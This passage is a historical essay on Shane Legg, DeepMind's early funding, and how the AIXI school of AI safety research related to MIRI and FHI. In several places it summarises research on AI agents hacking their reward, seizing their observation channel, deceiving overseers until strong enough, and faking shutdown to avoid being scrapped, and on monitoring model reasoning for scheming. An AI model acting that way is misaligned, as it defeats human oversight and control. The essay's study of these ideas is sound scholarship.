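Legg is more reserved about Yudkowsky, the institute's main researcher. He notes that Yudkowsky had written a number of documents on safety, ethics and developing Friendly AI, but that none had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal. He adds that SIAI followed work on AIXI with interest, as the only comprehensive mathematical theory of machine superintelligence, and listed one of Hutter's papers among its core readings.

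The section doesn't mention that AIXI might seize its reward. In 2008, the only person Legg named as studying whether AIXI theory could help with safety was Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with Yudkowsky's institute, SIAI. Legg hoped his own introduction to AIXI would encourage others to join in.

After Legg finished, SIAI awarded him a $10,000 prize. He also won a postdoctoral grant from the Swiss foundation, and by October 2009 he was working at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London.

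### Which problem to solve first

In 2008 Yudkowsky was publishing a long series of essays on Overcoming Bias, and Legg argued with him in the comments. Legg understood Yudkowsky's strategy as working out an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. He thought this was risky. People who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so somebody less careful would build it first. Legg's aim was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that mattered.

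Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI problems are AGI problems in which "large sections of the solution space have been crossed out as unstable". In other words, he was working on AGI too, but only on designs that he thought could stay safe. Legg replied that his own point still held, because SIAI was one small group among many around the world and was trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He thought SIAI was therefore unlikely to build AGI first, and its work was unlikely to affect the future.

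The disagreement depends on whether safety comes in degrees. Suppose a careful group has a 2% chance of building the first AGI and a 90% chance of making it safe, while anyone else's would be safe 10% of the time. The overall chance of a safe outcome is

$$0.02\times 0.9+0.98\times 0.1=11.6\%$$

Doubling the careful group's chance of coming first raises the total only to 13.2%, while making everyone else slightly safer, from 10% to 15%, raises it to 16.5%. So Legg is right on these numbers. But if Yudkowsky was right that most designs are unstable, the other groups' chance of safety would stay close to zero even with modest precautions, and the careful group's work would be almost the only hope.

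Legg wrote that a machine whose builders had never considered safety would almost certainly kill everyone, and that he would prefer one that would only probably do so. He thought even that improvement was worthwhile because most AI researchers he spoke to about AGI safety, including some who expected superintelligent machines within decades, considered the idea "nuts". A commenter called Vladimir objected that nature kills people who have maximised their chances as readily as those who leap blindly. Legg answered that people totally committed to Friendly AI theory would also die if somebody else launched the first AGI.

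His background in universal AI shows in another exchange. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring a mind's power by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. Legg, who had spent years defining machine intelligence, objected that this ignores how the space is arranged. A tiny target is trivial to find if every slope leads towards it, so a very simple algorithm could get an enormous score. Even a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the slopes lead elsewhere.

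They also differed over whether a superintelligent machine would take any notice of human morality. Yudkowsky compared morality to an arbitrary property of a sentence, such as whether the sum of its letters, converted to numbers, has two square factors. Anybody could work this out, but nobody would bother. Legg replied that people express moral judgements constantly, in politics, in soap operas and on the phone to friends, so a machine among people would need to understand morality to predict what they do. He didn't claim that this understanding would make the machine behave morally. The machine could use it either to deliver people into paradise or to get rid of them.

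Legg partly conceded one point. He had argued for building a machine that only made predictions, using something like context tree weighting, a statistical method also used in MC-AIXI, the best-known approximation of AIXI. Vladimir suggested that such a system might come to treat its own hardware and the outside world as parts of one computation. Legg said this made intuitive sense to him. He wrote that a file-compression program on a gigantic computer is still only a compression program, but that the line between it and a system that starts using its surroundings as a resource might be very thin, and that would be "really bad news".

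### From a critic to a founder

In 2009 Legg wrote on his blog that SIAI seemed to consider AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system could be safe (quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*). He called this "betting on one horse", and a highly constrained one. He preferred a kind of venture capital company for AGI that would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

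That Halloween he gave a talk in London to about 50 people. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide, which set out a scenario for the early 2020s. Legg assumed that by then desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms based on neural networks, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would therefore be building AGI modelled on the brain. The most promising groups would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the machines they had used for development, and superintelligence might appear suddenly.

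Legg ended the slide by predicting that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI by then. He evidently still expected AGI to arrive before a theory of how to make it safe. He could reasonably conclude from this that he should help to build it, and he founded a company the following year. Yudkowsky could accept the same forecast and conclude that another competitor would make things worse.

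Legg had been running DeepMind with his co-founders for about a year when he answered written questions about AI risk for LessWrong. He gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. If people built AI badly, he put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He considered prolonged suffering unlikely, because he expected a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people to do it efficiently. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen.

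When asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI, Legg called it a chicken and egg problem. He said people didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a "concrete and grounded understanding of AGI". This is an awkward position for someone who studied AIXI, a highly abstract agent. His objection applies to the theorems about delusion boxes as much as to Yudkowsky's essays. A LessWrong commenter replied that researchers can understand a range of designs, and check that they are all safe, without building any of them.

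Legg also thought the study of AI risk needed much more money, but that the main obstacle was cultural. He expected mainstream researchers to start worrying only when AGI seemed likely within their own lifetimes. He warned that by then companies and governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

### How DeepMind got its first money

Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, at University College London in 2009. The two founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. They aimed to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems, a goal few investors at the time would have taken seriously.

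Legg already had a way to reach a possible investor, Peter Thiel, through SIAI's Singularity Summit. His thesis had discussed the conference and named Thiel among its speakers. At the 2010 Summit, Legg presented a test that scored programs on more than 1,000 environments. He had tried it on MC-AIXI. Bayesian Investor's *quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), an attendee's note, calls his talk the most interesting at the event. Legg had apparently done much of the work on the test the week before.

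Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI introduced Hassabis and Legg to their "first major funder" at a conference MIRI organised. They count the introduction among MIRI's effects that they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". They have no obvious reason to invent a part in founding a company whose work they oppose, though the claim makes MIRI look influential.

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, gives Yudkowsky a personal role. As Millicosm's *Book Review* retells it, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. A passage on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, describes Yudkowsky only as the host of an annual conference, funded by Thiel, where Hassabis met Thiel and won his backing.

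The New York Times gives Hassabis's side of the story, which Business Insider summarizes. By that account, Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he opened by saying that the bishop and the knight have the same value but very different strengths, and that the best players understand this. Thiel agreed to see Hassabis and his co-founders the next day, and later invested about $2.25 million. It was DeepMind's first significant investment, and one of Thiel's first outside the Silicon Valley circle.

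These accounts are more compatible than they first appear, and differ mainly over who deserves the credit. An introduction explains how the founders reached Thiel, and the chess remark explains why he agreed to hear more. Three of the four accounts include a connection to SIAI's conference, and Legg's part in it is the best explanation of why a London neuroscientist went there to look for money.

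The introduction doesn't show that Thiel paid for safety research. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, gives a different motive: Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because it went so clearly against conventional opinion. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The resulting shortage of money led the founders to sell DeepMind to Google in 2014.

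Writers sometimes name Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as another of the original backers. He corrected this in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, saying that he had taken no part in the first round. His fund invested in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The text was changed after his comment.

Tallinn's link with SIAI was intellectual as well as financial. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he told Karnofsky that SIAI was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He knew little about its research and thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. Rationalist writing had therefore convinced one of DeepMind's funders, but his money arrived after the founders had chosen their aim and begun work.

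### What Legg and Hassabis brought

The clearest trace of universal AI at DeepMind is the company's original goal of building a single general learner. In his thesis, Legg proposed guiding artificial evolution with his and Hutter's intelligence measure, which favours programs that do well in many environments. Researchers would begin with trivial problems and gradually add harder ones, checking each time that the programs could still solve the old ones. Legg admitted that nobody knew how well this would work.

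He said something similar in 2011, in reply to a question on the LessWrong questionnaire about what achievement would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn to play a really wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding from one to another. Researchers were already testing MC-AIXI on games. By the time of the Halloween talk it was learning draughts, and chess was to follow. In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play several Atari games from the screen.

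That program combined a neural network with Q-learning and used neither Solomonoff's prior nor AIXI's planning. Legg took his definition of success from AIXI but had to look elsewhere for a method. He had already written in his thesis that attempts to turn the universal theories into practical methods had produced "a mere shadow" of the originals, and he had devoted a chapter to mathematical limits on how general a computable learner can be.

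Legg was already drawing on neuroscience before he met Hassabis. In 2008 he reported evidence that the whole neocortex may use a single learning mechanism. In one experiment, scientists rewired a ferret's brain at birth so that the visual area received sound and the hearing area received vision, and each area learned to process its new input. He suggested starting artificial evolution from a rough model of the neocortex, because starting near a working design would make the search far easier. In the 2009 talk he discussed experiments in which researchers switched parts of the reward-learning system on and off in mice.

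So both founders shared an interest in neuroscience, though Hassabis had more training in it and reportedly played the main part in winning over Thiel. The company's current definition of AGI comes from this neuroscience background. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives the human brain no special place.

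In 2019 Legg recruited Hutter, who developed universal AI, to DeepMind as a senior research scientist. The company was already nine years old, so Hutter's arrival was a result of Legg's success and can't explain DeepMind's original aim.

### What Legg has said about safety since

Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist from the start, and became chief AGI scientist when it merged with Google Brain in 2023. According to TIME, he also led its technical AGI safety team. In job interviews he told applicants how soon he thought AGI could arrive and what the risks were, to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future.

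By 2023 Legg was more hopeful than he had been at Halloween 2009. He gave a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. He argued that researchers had dealt with many of the difficulties early writers had foreseen, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to change their views. He said that DeepMind was using much the same alignment techniques as other companies for Gemini, the large model Google was then preparing, and that more interesting ones might be needed a generation or two later. These remarks do not suggest a safety programme built on theorems about AIXI.

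His own proposal is *System Two Safety*. Psychologists use "System 2" for slow, deliberate thought, and Legg proposes that an AI should reason explicitly about the ethics of what it might do. He calls an AGI safe if it is at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He presented this as "the obvious thing" to do and invited the audience to tell him afterwards why it was a terrible idea. One objection comes from Legg himself, who pointed out in 2008 that a machine can understand human morality perfectly and use that knowledge against people. The proposal therefore needs a machine that also acts on its ethical conclusions. Legg was still recommending the approach two years later, according to Few Tokens' *Shane legg*, a summary of his December 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry.

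In that interview Legg kept to 2028 but was more specific about what he expected. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds on "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would cover tasks such as composing symphonies or inventing scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

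In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, with Legg as managing editor and one of three directors. Their opening essay lists loss of control over self-improving systems among the risks. Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slowing the release of frontier models without pausing research, and Legg described this as "worth considering". The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), adds that Legg wanted the industry to discuss seriously how this would work. In 2008 he had told Yudkowsky that one careful group could not protect anyone if somebody else launched first. A slowdown that included DeepMind's rivals would address that problem.

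One of the DeepMind Institute's first essays, by the DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, discusses reading a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming or deception. They found a worrying decline in how much reasoning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reveals, and argued that regulation could help because competition weakens companies' motive to keep reasoning readable. The institute says its essays are not Google's official view. Reading a model's reasoning has no counterpart in universal AI, because AIXI produces no reasoning to read.

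## References, co-authors, funders and employers

Legg links the AIXI school to SIAI, but he co-wrote only a few of the school's safety papers. Most were written by people who had different employers and funders and had read different work. Their papers show where they worked, whom they cited and sometimes who funded them, so they are broader evidence than Legg's links alone of how far the school depended on neighbouring groups.

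### Where the papers came from

| Paper | Where it appeared | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Ring on self-modification, 2011 | AGI conference | AgroParisTech, IDSIA |
| Ring and Orseau on the delusion box, 2011 | AGI conference | IDSIA, AgroParisTech |
| *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, 2016 | AGI conference | Australian National University |
| Orseau and Armstrong on interruption, 2016 | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence | DeepMind, FHI, MIRI |
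| Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards, 2017 | International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence | Australian National University, DeepMind |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017 | Preprint | DeepMind |
| Cohen and Hutter on pessimism, 2020 | Conference on Learning Theory | Oxford, DeepMind |
| Everitt and colleagues on reward tampering, 2021 | *Synthese* | DeepMind |
| Cohen, Hutter and Osborne on intervening in reward, 2022 | *AI Magazine* | Oxford, DeepMind |
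| Ebtekar and Cohen on Golden Handcuffs, 2026 | Preprint | University of California, Berkeley |

The AGI conference, which began in 2008, is a small annual meeting for people who hope to build general AI. From 2016 the school also published in venues read by specialists in probability and learning theory. *Synthese* is a philosophy journal.

In 2011 neither Ring nor Orseau worked for an organisation devoted to AI safety. Orseau taught at AgroParisTech, a French college of agriculture and life sciences, which shared his unit with the national institute for agricultural research. Six papers in a row, starting with the interruption paper, have an author at DeepMind.

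The interruption paper has the most mixed origins. Armstrong listed two affiliations on it, FHI in Oxford and MIRI in Berkeley. In the university's announcement, *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, Pickles adds that Armstrong held FHI's Alexander Tamas fellowship, named after a technology investor. MIRI (2016) reported in its June newsletter that outlets including BBC News, Newsweek and Gizmodo had covered the paper, and called the coverage often hyperbolic. In the same newsletter, MIRI announced Everitt and colleagues' paper on self-modification as work by Hutter's group, based on results from a MIRIx workshop. By mid-2016, MIRI therefore had a direct connection to two of the school's new papers.

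### What the references show

In the table below, a work belongs to the school if its authors include Hutter, Legg, Ring, Orseau, Leike, Everitt or Cohen. It belongs to the neighbours if its authors include Yudkowsky, Soares or Fallenstein of MIRI, or Armstrong or the philosopher Nick Bostrom of FHI. A joint work belongs to both.

| Paper | References | School | MIRI or FHI | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
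| Ring and Orseau, 2011 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everitt and Hutter, 2016 | 23 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026 | 52 | 21 | 2 | 0 |

The rule leaves out some people with looser connections, such as Dewey, who later worked at FHI, and Owain Evans, another Oxford researcher. Including these two would raise the 2016 figure to seven and the 2026 figure to three.

Ring and Orseau's six references are two works by Hutter, two of their own, one by Schmidhuber and one by Solomonoff. They mention Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine only to point out that it would use the delusion box too. They write about short-circuits, shortcuts and drug use, and never use the word "wireheading", the usual term on LessWrong.

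This is good evidence that their arguments didn't depend on work from Yudkowsky's circle, but weaker evidence about where they got the idea. The paper is only ten pages long, including references, so they had little room for history. They cite Hutter's 2005 book for the definition of AIXI without mentioning that it also discusses reward hacking, so they could also have left out a predecessor whose emails they had read.

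By 2016 neighbouring groups were as prominent in Everitt and Hutter's references as the AIXI school itself. The first sentence of their paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to explain why specifying good goals matters. They take open problems for later work from two MIRI reports. They also cite Bostrom and Dewey for earlier proposals about learning values, which they call "speculative or vague". Of the neighbouring groups' work, only Armstrong's paper contributes to the mathematics.

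Everitt and Hutter also cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose work predates all of these groups. In 1974 he imagined a machine that would give people any experience they liked while they floated inside it, and asked whether they would plug in. Everitt and Hutter observe that a reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, while an agent that cares about the state of the world would stay out. Someone who had read Nozick could therefore have arrived at the worry about AIXI without reading about it on a mailing list.

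Ten years later the proportions had changed again. Five of the 52 references in Ebtekar and Cohen's paper have Stuart Russell or his former student Dylan Hadfield-Menell among their authors, which fits a paper written at Russell's university. Ebtekar and Cohen cite seven academic works for the claim that a capable reward-maximiser may wirehead, hack its reward or seek power. The earliest is Orseau and Ring's paper on self-modification, not their paper that introduced the delusion box, so even researchers within the school can cite the wrong one of two companion papers.

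Ebtekar and Cohen cite two papers by the neighbours, the 2015 corrigibility paper and the interruption paper, to compare their own agent with one that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button. But it may learn that its operator expects the button to work and will scrap any machine whose button fails, so it pretends to shut down when someone presses it. It loses reward by doing this, and it might try to persuade people or gain power to avoid such losses. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their own agent to be more robust because a fall in its own expectations triggers the handover, without anyone pressing a button. They use neither paper in their proofs.

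The share of references to MIRI and FHI therefore rises from zero to 22%, then falls to 4%. Three papers by different people can't establish a trend for the whole school, but they rule out a steady drift towards rationalist writing. They also show that the school cited MIRI and FHI most heavily soon after Bostrom's book and MIRI's first technical reports appeared.

### What MIRI took from Hutter and Legg

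MIRI's debt is easier to see because its researchers described it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the institute's research programme. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to state precisely how well a given agent would do in the real world, which requires a set of possible worlds, a probability for each, and a way to score what happens in them.

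Solomonoff had supplied all three for prediction, and Hutter had supplied them for action. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that Hutter and Legg's intelligence measure "is the type of formalization we are looking for".

Soares and Fallenstein used chess to defend the study of an ideal that nobody can run. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the tree of possible moves. Searching the full tree is infeasible, but the description gave programmers the concepts they needed to design and judge practical shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence. Hutter had offered AIXI with a similar aim.

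They then explained that his answer wasn't enough, because an embedded agent should consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody knew how to define that set or prefer the simpler worlds in it.

The measure also scores agents by what they observe. Soares and Fallenstein expected the highest-scoring agents to be those that find clever ways to seize their observation channel. They thought that if people punished such attempts, the agent would learn to deceive and placate them until it was strong enough to stop doing so.

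Scoring the world directly leads to a third problem. Suppose people want an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is a program that simulates quantum physics, somebody has to work out which parts of the program's state count as atoms. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification.

The warning about the observation channel is Ring and Orseau's conclusion in informal words. But Soares and Fallenstein cite a report by Soares for this point, and their 56 references include three works by Hutter and his co-authors and none by Ring or Orseau. They knew the earlier work, since in the same year Fallenstein and Soares based a paper on Orseau and Ring's framework. Researchers can therefore know a work well without citing it, so Ring and Orseau may have known Yudkowsky's work even though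 they don't mention him.

Soares and Fallenstein presented ontology identification as a gap in the approach of Hutter and Legg. Two years later Everitt and Hutter took the problem from Soares and put it on their own list of open questions, along with corrigibility. Others also noticed the difficulty. In May 2011 Peter de Blanc published a report at the Singularity Institute on what happens to an agent's values when its model of the world changes, and Hibbard met a similar problem that year.

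The two groups also worked on the same problem in logic. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses. A real reasoner might know exactly how a complicated machine works and still be unable to say which chute a ball will come out of, because working it out takes too long. In 2013 Hutter and three colleagues defined a way to assign probabilities to logical statements with several attractive properties. In a MIRI report of the same year, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program could even approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein discuss both results as parts of one unfinished investigation.

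### Shared conferences and prizes

The school and its neighbours were publishing in the same proceedings by August 2011. The proceedings of that month's AGI conference in Mountain View, California, contain the papers by Orseau, Ring and Dewey, along with Yudkowsky's "Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI". Schmidhuber was one of the three editors. The proceedings of the following year's conference in Oxford contain Orseau and Ring's paper on space-time embedded agents and a paper on logical probability by Demski, who later worked at MIRI.

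Anyone who attended these meetings could have heard both sides. But the 2011 papers were submitted before the conference, so meeting there can't explain where the delusion box came from, though it could explain why MIRI's researchers took up Orseau and Ring's framework so quickly.

The conferences also awarded prizes to members of the school. According to Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, Orseau and Ring received the Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize in 2011 and the Kurzweil Award for Best Idea in 2012. Both prizes were for finished papers, so they can't have funded the work.

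### Who paid

Ring and Orseau thank nobody and name no funder in their paper. Public research institutions paid their salaries and, as far as the paper shows, attached no condition about AI safety. Hutter's group in Canberra had grants from the Australian Research Council, a government body that funds university research in most fields. In their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter thank only Leike and Jarryd Martin for comments, and both were members of the group.

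Money for AI safety came later, in 2018, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gave Hutter a grant to study how people could control a universal AI. Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, had written the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards with Everitt and Hutter. The school was already doing the kind of work the grant paid for. The grant came after Everitt's first theorems on wireheading and before most of Cohen's papers, so it could have influenced only the later papers.

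By 2026 the connection with effective altruism was closer. Ebtekar and Cohen name two funders. One is the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, which Russell founded in 2016 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, then the main effective altruist funder of AI safety. The other is MATS Research, which trains newcomers to the field by pairing them with experienced researchers. Ebtekar and Cohen also thank Cole Wyeth for feedback, and people at Agent Foundations, a 2026 conference at Carnegie Mellon University, for discussions. MIRI had used the phrase "agent foundations" for its research programme twelve years earlier.

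Of the three papers in the second table, this one has the clearest link to effective altruist money, yet it has hardly any references to MIRI or FHI. Its safety theorem depends on the universal prior and on stopping complexity, the length of the shortest rule that picks out a particular moment in a history. Vladimir Vovk and Dusko Pavlovic introduced that measure in 2017, in work on prediction. The funders probably affected whether Ebtekar and Cohen had time to write the paper, but the proof doesn't depend on any idea the funders supplied.

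A funder can also shape research by choosing whom to support, and a paper's acknowledgements don't show which projects went unfunded. If funders prefer theorists who already worry about catastrophe, the school will produce more safety papers even if no funder suggests a topic.

### Four careers

Orseau has given the fullest account of his own motives. When Muehlhauser interviewed him in 2013, he had been an associate professor at AgroParisTech since finishing his doctorate in 2007. His stated aim was to build a practical theory of AGI. Asked why he and Ring had put the agent inside its environment, he said that at some point "you need to pull your head out of the sand". He added that people who work with robots already knew that an agent is part of its world. He called putting the agent there an obvious step, and said that as far as he and Ring knew, nobody had taken it from that point of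 view before.

Orseau also had security in mind. He expected future AGIs to face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts", so he thought their designers should not assume that code and memory are out of reach. He told critics who found the new framework too hard to use that they should blame the real world. He didn't mention human extinction or Friendly AI, which supports the view that he reached embedded agents by trying to make AIXI realistic. But people don't always list everything that influenced them, and he had little reason to do so in an interview about theory.

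Orseau brought up, unprompted, the example of an anvil falling on an agent, which Yudkowsky's circle used against AIXI. This suggests that he knew MIRI's arguments by then. He partly disagreed with them. He said that if the anvil hits only the agent's body, an ordinary agent can predict that it will lose its sensors and receive no further reward, and that the difficulty begins when something can alter its brain.

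By 2016 Orseau was at DeepMind, where Legg was chief scientist. Everitt also joined the company. He explained why he worked on AI safety more plainly in his early papers than in any interview. He and Hutter end the 2016 paper by citing Kurzweil and Bostrom for the view that people will eventually create systems far more intelligent than themselves, and they conclude that finding a theory for controlling such systems is crucial. Bostrom worked at Oxford and had long been in touch with Yudkowsky's circle, so by 2016 the rationalists had helped to motivate Everitt's work, wherever his mathematics came from.

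Leike moved between the most groups. As Hutter's student, he solved the grain of truth problem with two MIRI researchers. He then led the gridworlds work at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI in 2021, where he became joint head of a team set up to control AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that safety had come second to new products, and went to Anthropic. His best-known research at these companies is on training models with human judgements of their behaviour, and it does not use AIXI or the universal prior.

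Cohen took his doctorate at Oxford, where his 2022 co-author Michael Osborne is a professor, and then went to Berkeley. He publishes in both academic and AI safety venues. For example, the argument about intervening in reward appeared in *AI Magazine*, and he defended it at length on LessWrong. Unlike Leike, he has kept using the universal prior.

Hutter's network can explain most of these moves without MIRI or effective altruism. Orseau, Everitt and Leike all went to DeepMind, which Hutter's first student had helped to found. There they wrote mainly about finite worlds, neural networks and causal diagrams, while Cohen stayed in universities and kept to the older theory. Working for a company that builds products may have drawn the three at DeepMind towards methods that run on real computers. The job doesn't explain everything, though, because Everitt had already begun to move away from AIXI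 as a student, and Hutter kept working on universal AI after he joined DeepMind.

### How others tell the history

Published histories give the school a smaller part than one might expect from its theorems. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the history of AI existential safety into three eras. They describe the period before 2000 as mostly speculation, by writers such as I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge. They see a shift in the 2000s to rigorous reasoning with decision theory and Bayesian probability. In their third era, after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the field gained money, researchers and experiments.

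Their section on the second era, "The beginning of formal work on AI existential safety", is mainly about Yudkowsky and Bostrom. It describes Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. It also describes Bostrom's machine that turns the Earth into a paperclip factory, and his thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Omohundro's argument about AI drives and the 2015 result on shutdown buttons are covered too. AIXI and the delusion box don't appear in the section's main text.

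Most of these ideas are arguments in words. Burden and colleagues describe Yudkowsky's proposal as more of a design philosophy than a plan for building anything. The shutdown result, from 2015, is the most mathematical. AIXI fits their description of the era better than several of the works they chose, because it combines Bayesian probability with decision theory and dates from 2000. The delusion box also fits, because it modelled a safety problem in those terms in 2011.

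There is still a good case for their emphasis. Hutter's first paper on AIXI was about intelligence, not catastrophe, and Ring and Orseau wrote for a small conference. Bostrom's book won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding. Bostrom should get more space than Ring and Orseau in a history of how the subject became prominent, but not in a history of who first expressed its concerns in equations.

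The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) is a map of the field that Richard Mallah drew up for a conference. It borrows heavily from MIRI's two research agendas and from the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Fifteen people gave Mallah feedback, among them Leike, Krakovna, Soares, Christiano and Armstrong. Universal AI gets one short entry among the foundations. The entry suggests that the theory may be most useful for finding the limits of what agents can do. Mallah covers ways to avoid reward hacking elsewhere, under ten headings, most of them labels from Amodei and colleagues. He puts interruptibility under corrigibility, which is MIRI's term. Readers of the map would find several problems that the AIXI school had worked on, but they wouldn't learn about the school's work on them.

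Two of the AIXI school's central figures, Everitt and Hutter, wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) with Gary Lea. The review cites Ring and Orseau alongside Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, as well as the Chinese government's plan for AI and a study of teaching values to machines through stories. By 2018, Everitt and Hutter were presenting their work as part of one field, whatever its origins.

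Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, that share people, money and a vision of the future. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the AIXI school is separate, since all AGI research belongs to the bundle.

Kurzweil and SIAI's conference influenced Legg, which supports this view, as does the fact that the prizes for Ring and Orseau's papers came from people who shared the hope of building AGI. But a shared hope doesn't show who got which idea from whom, and a bundle that includes Yudkowsky, Legg and Goertzel must also include their disagreements. The view also explains little about Orseau in 2011, when he was a lecturer at an agricultural college whose references went no further than Solomonoff, Hutter and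 Schmidhuber.
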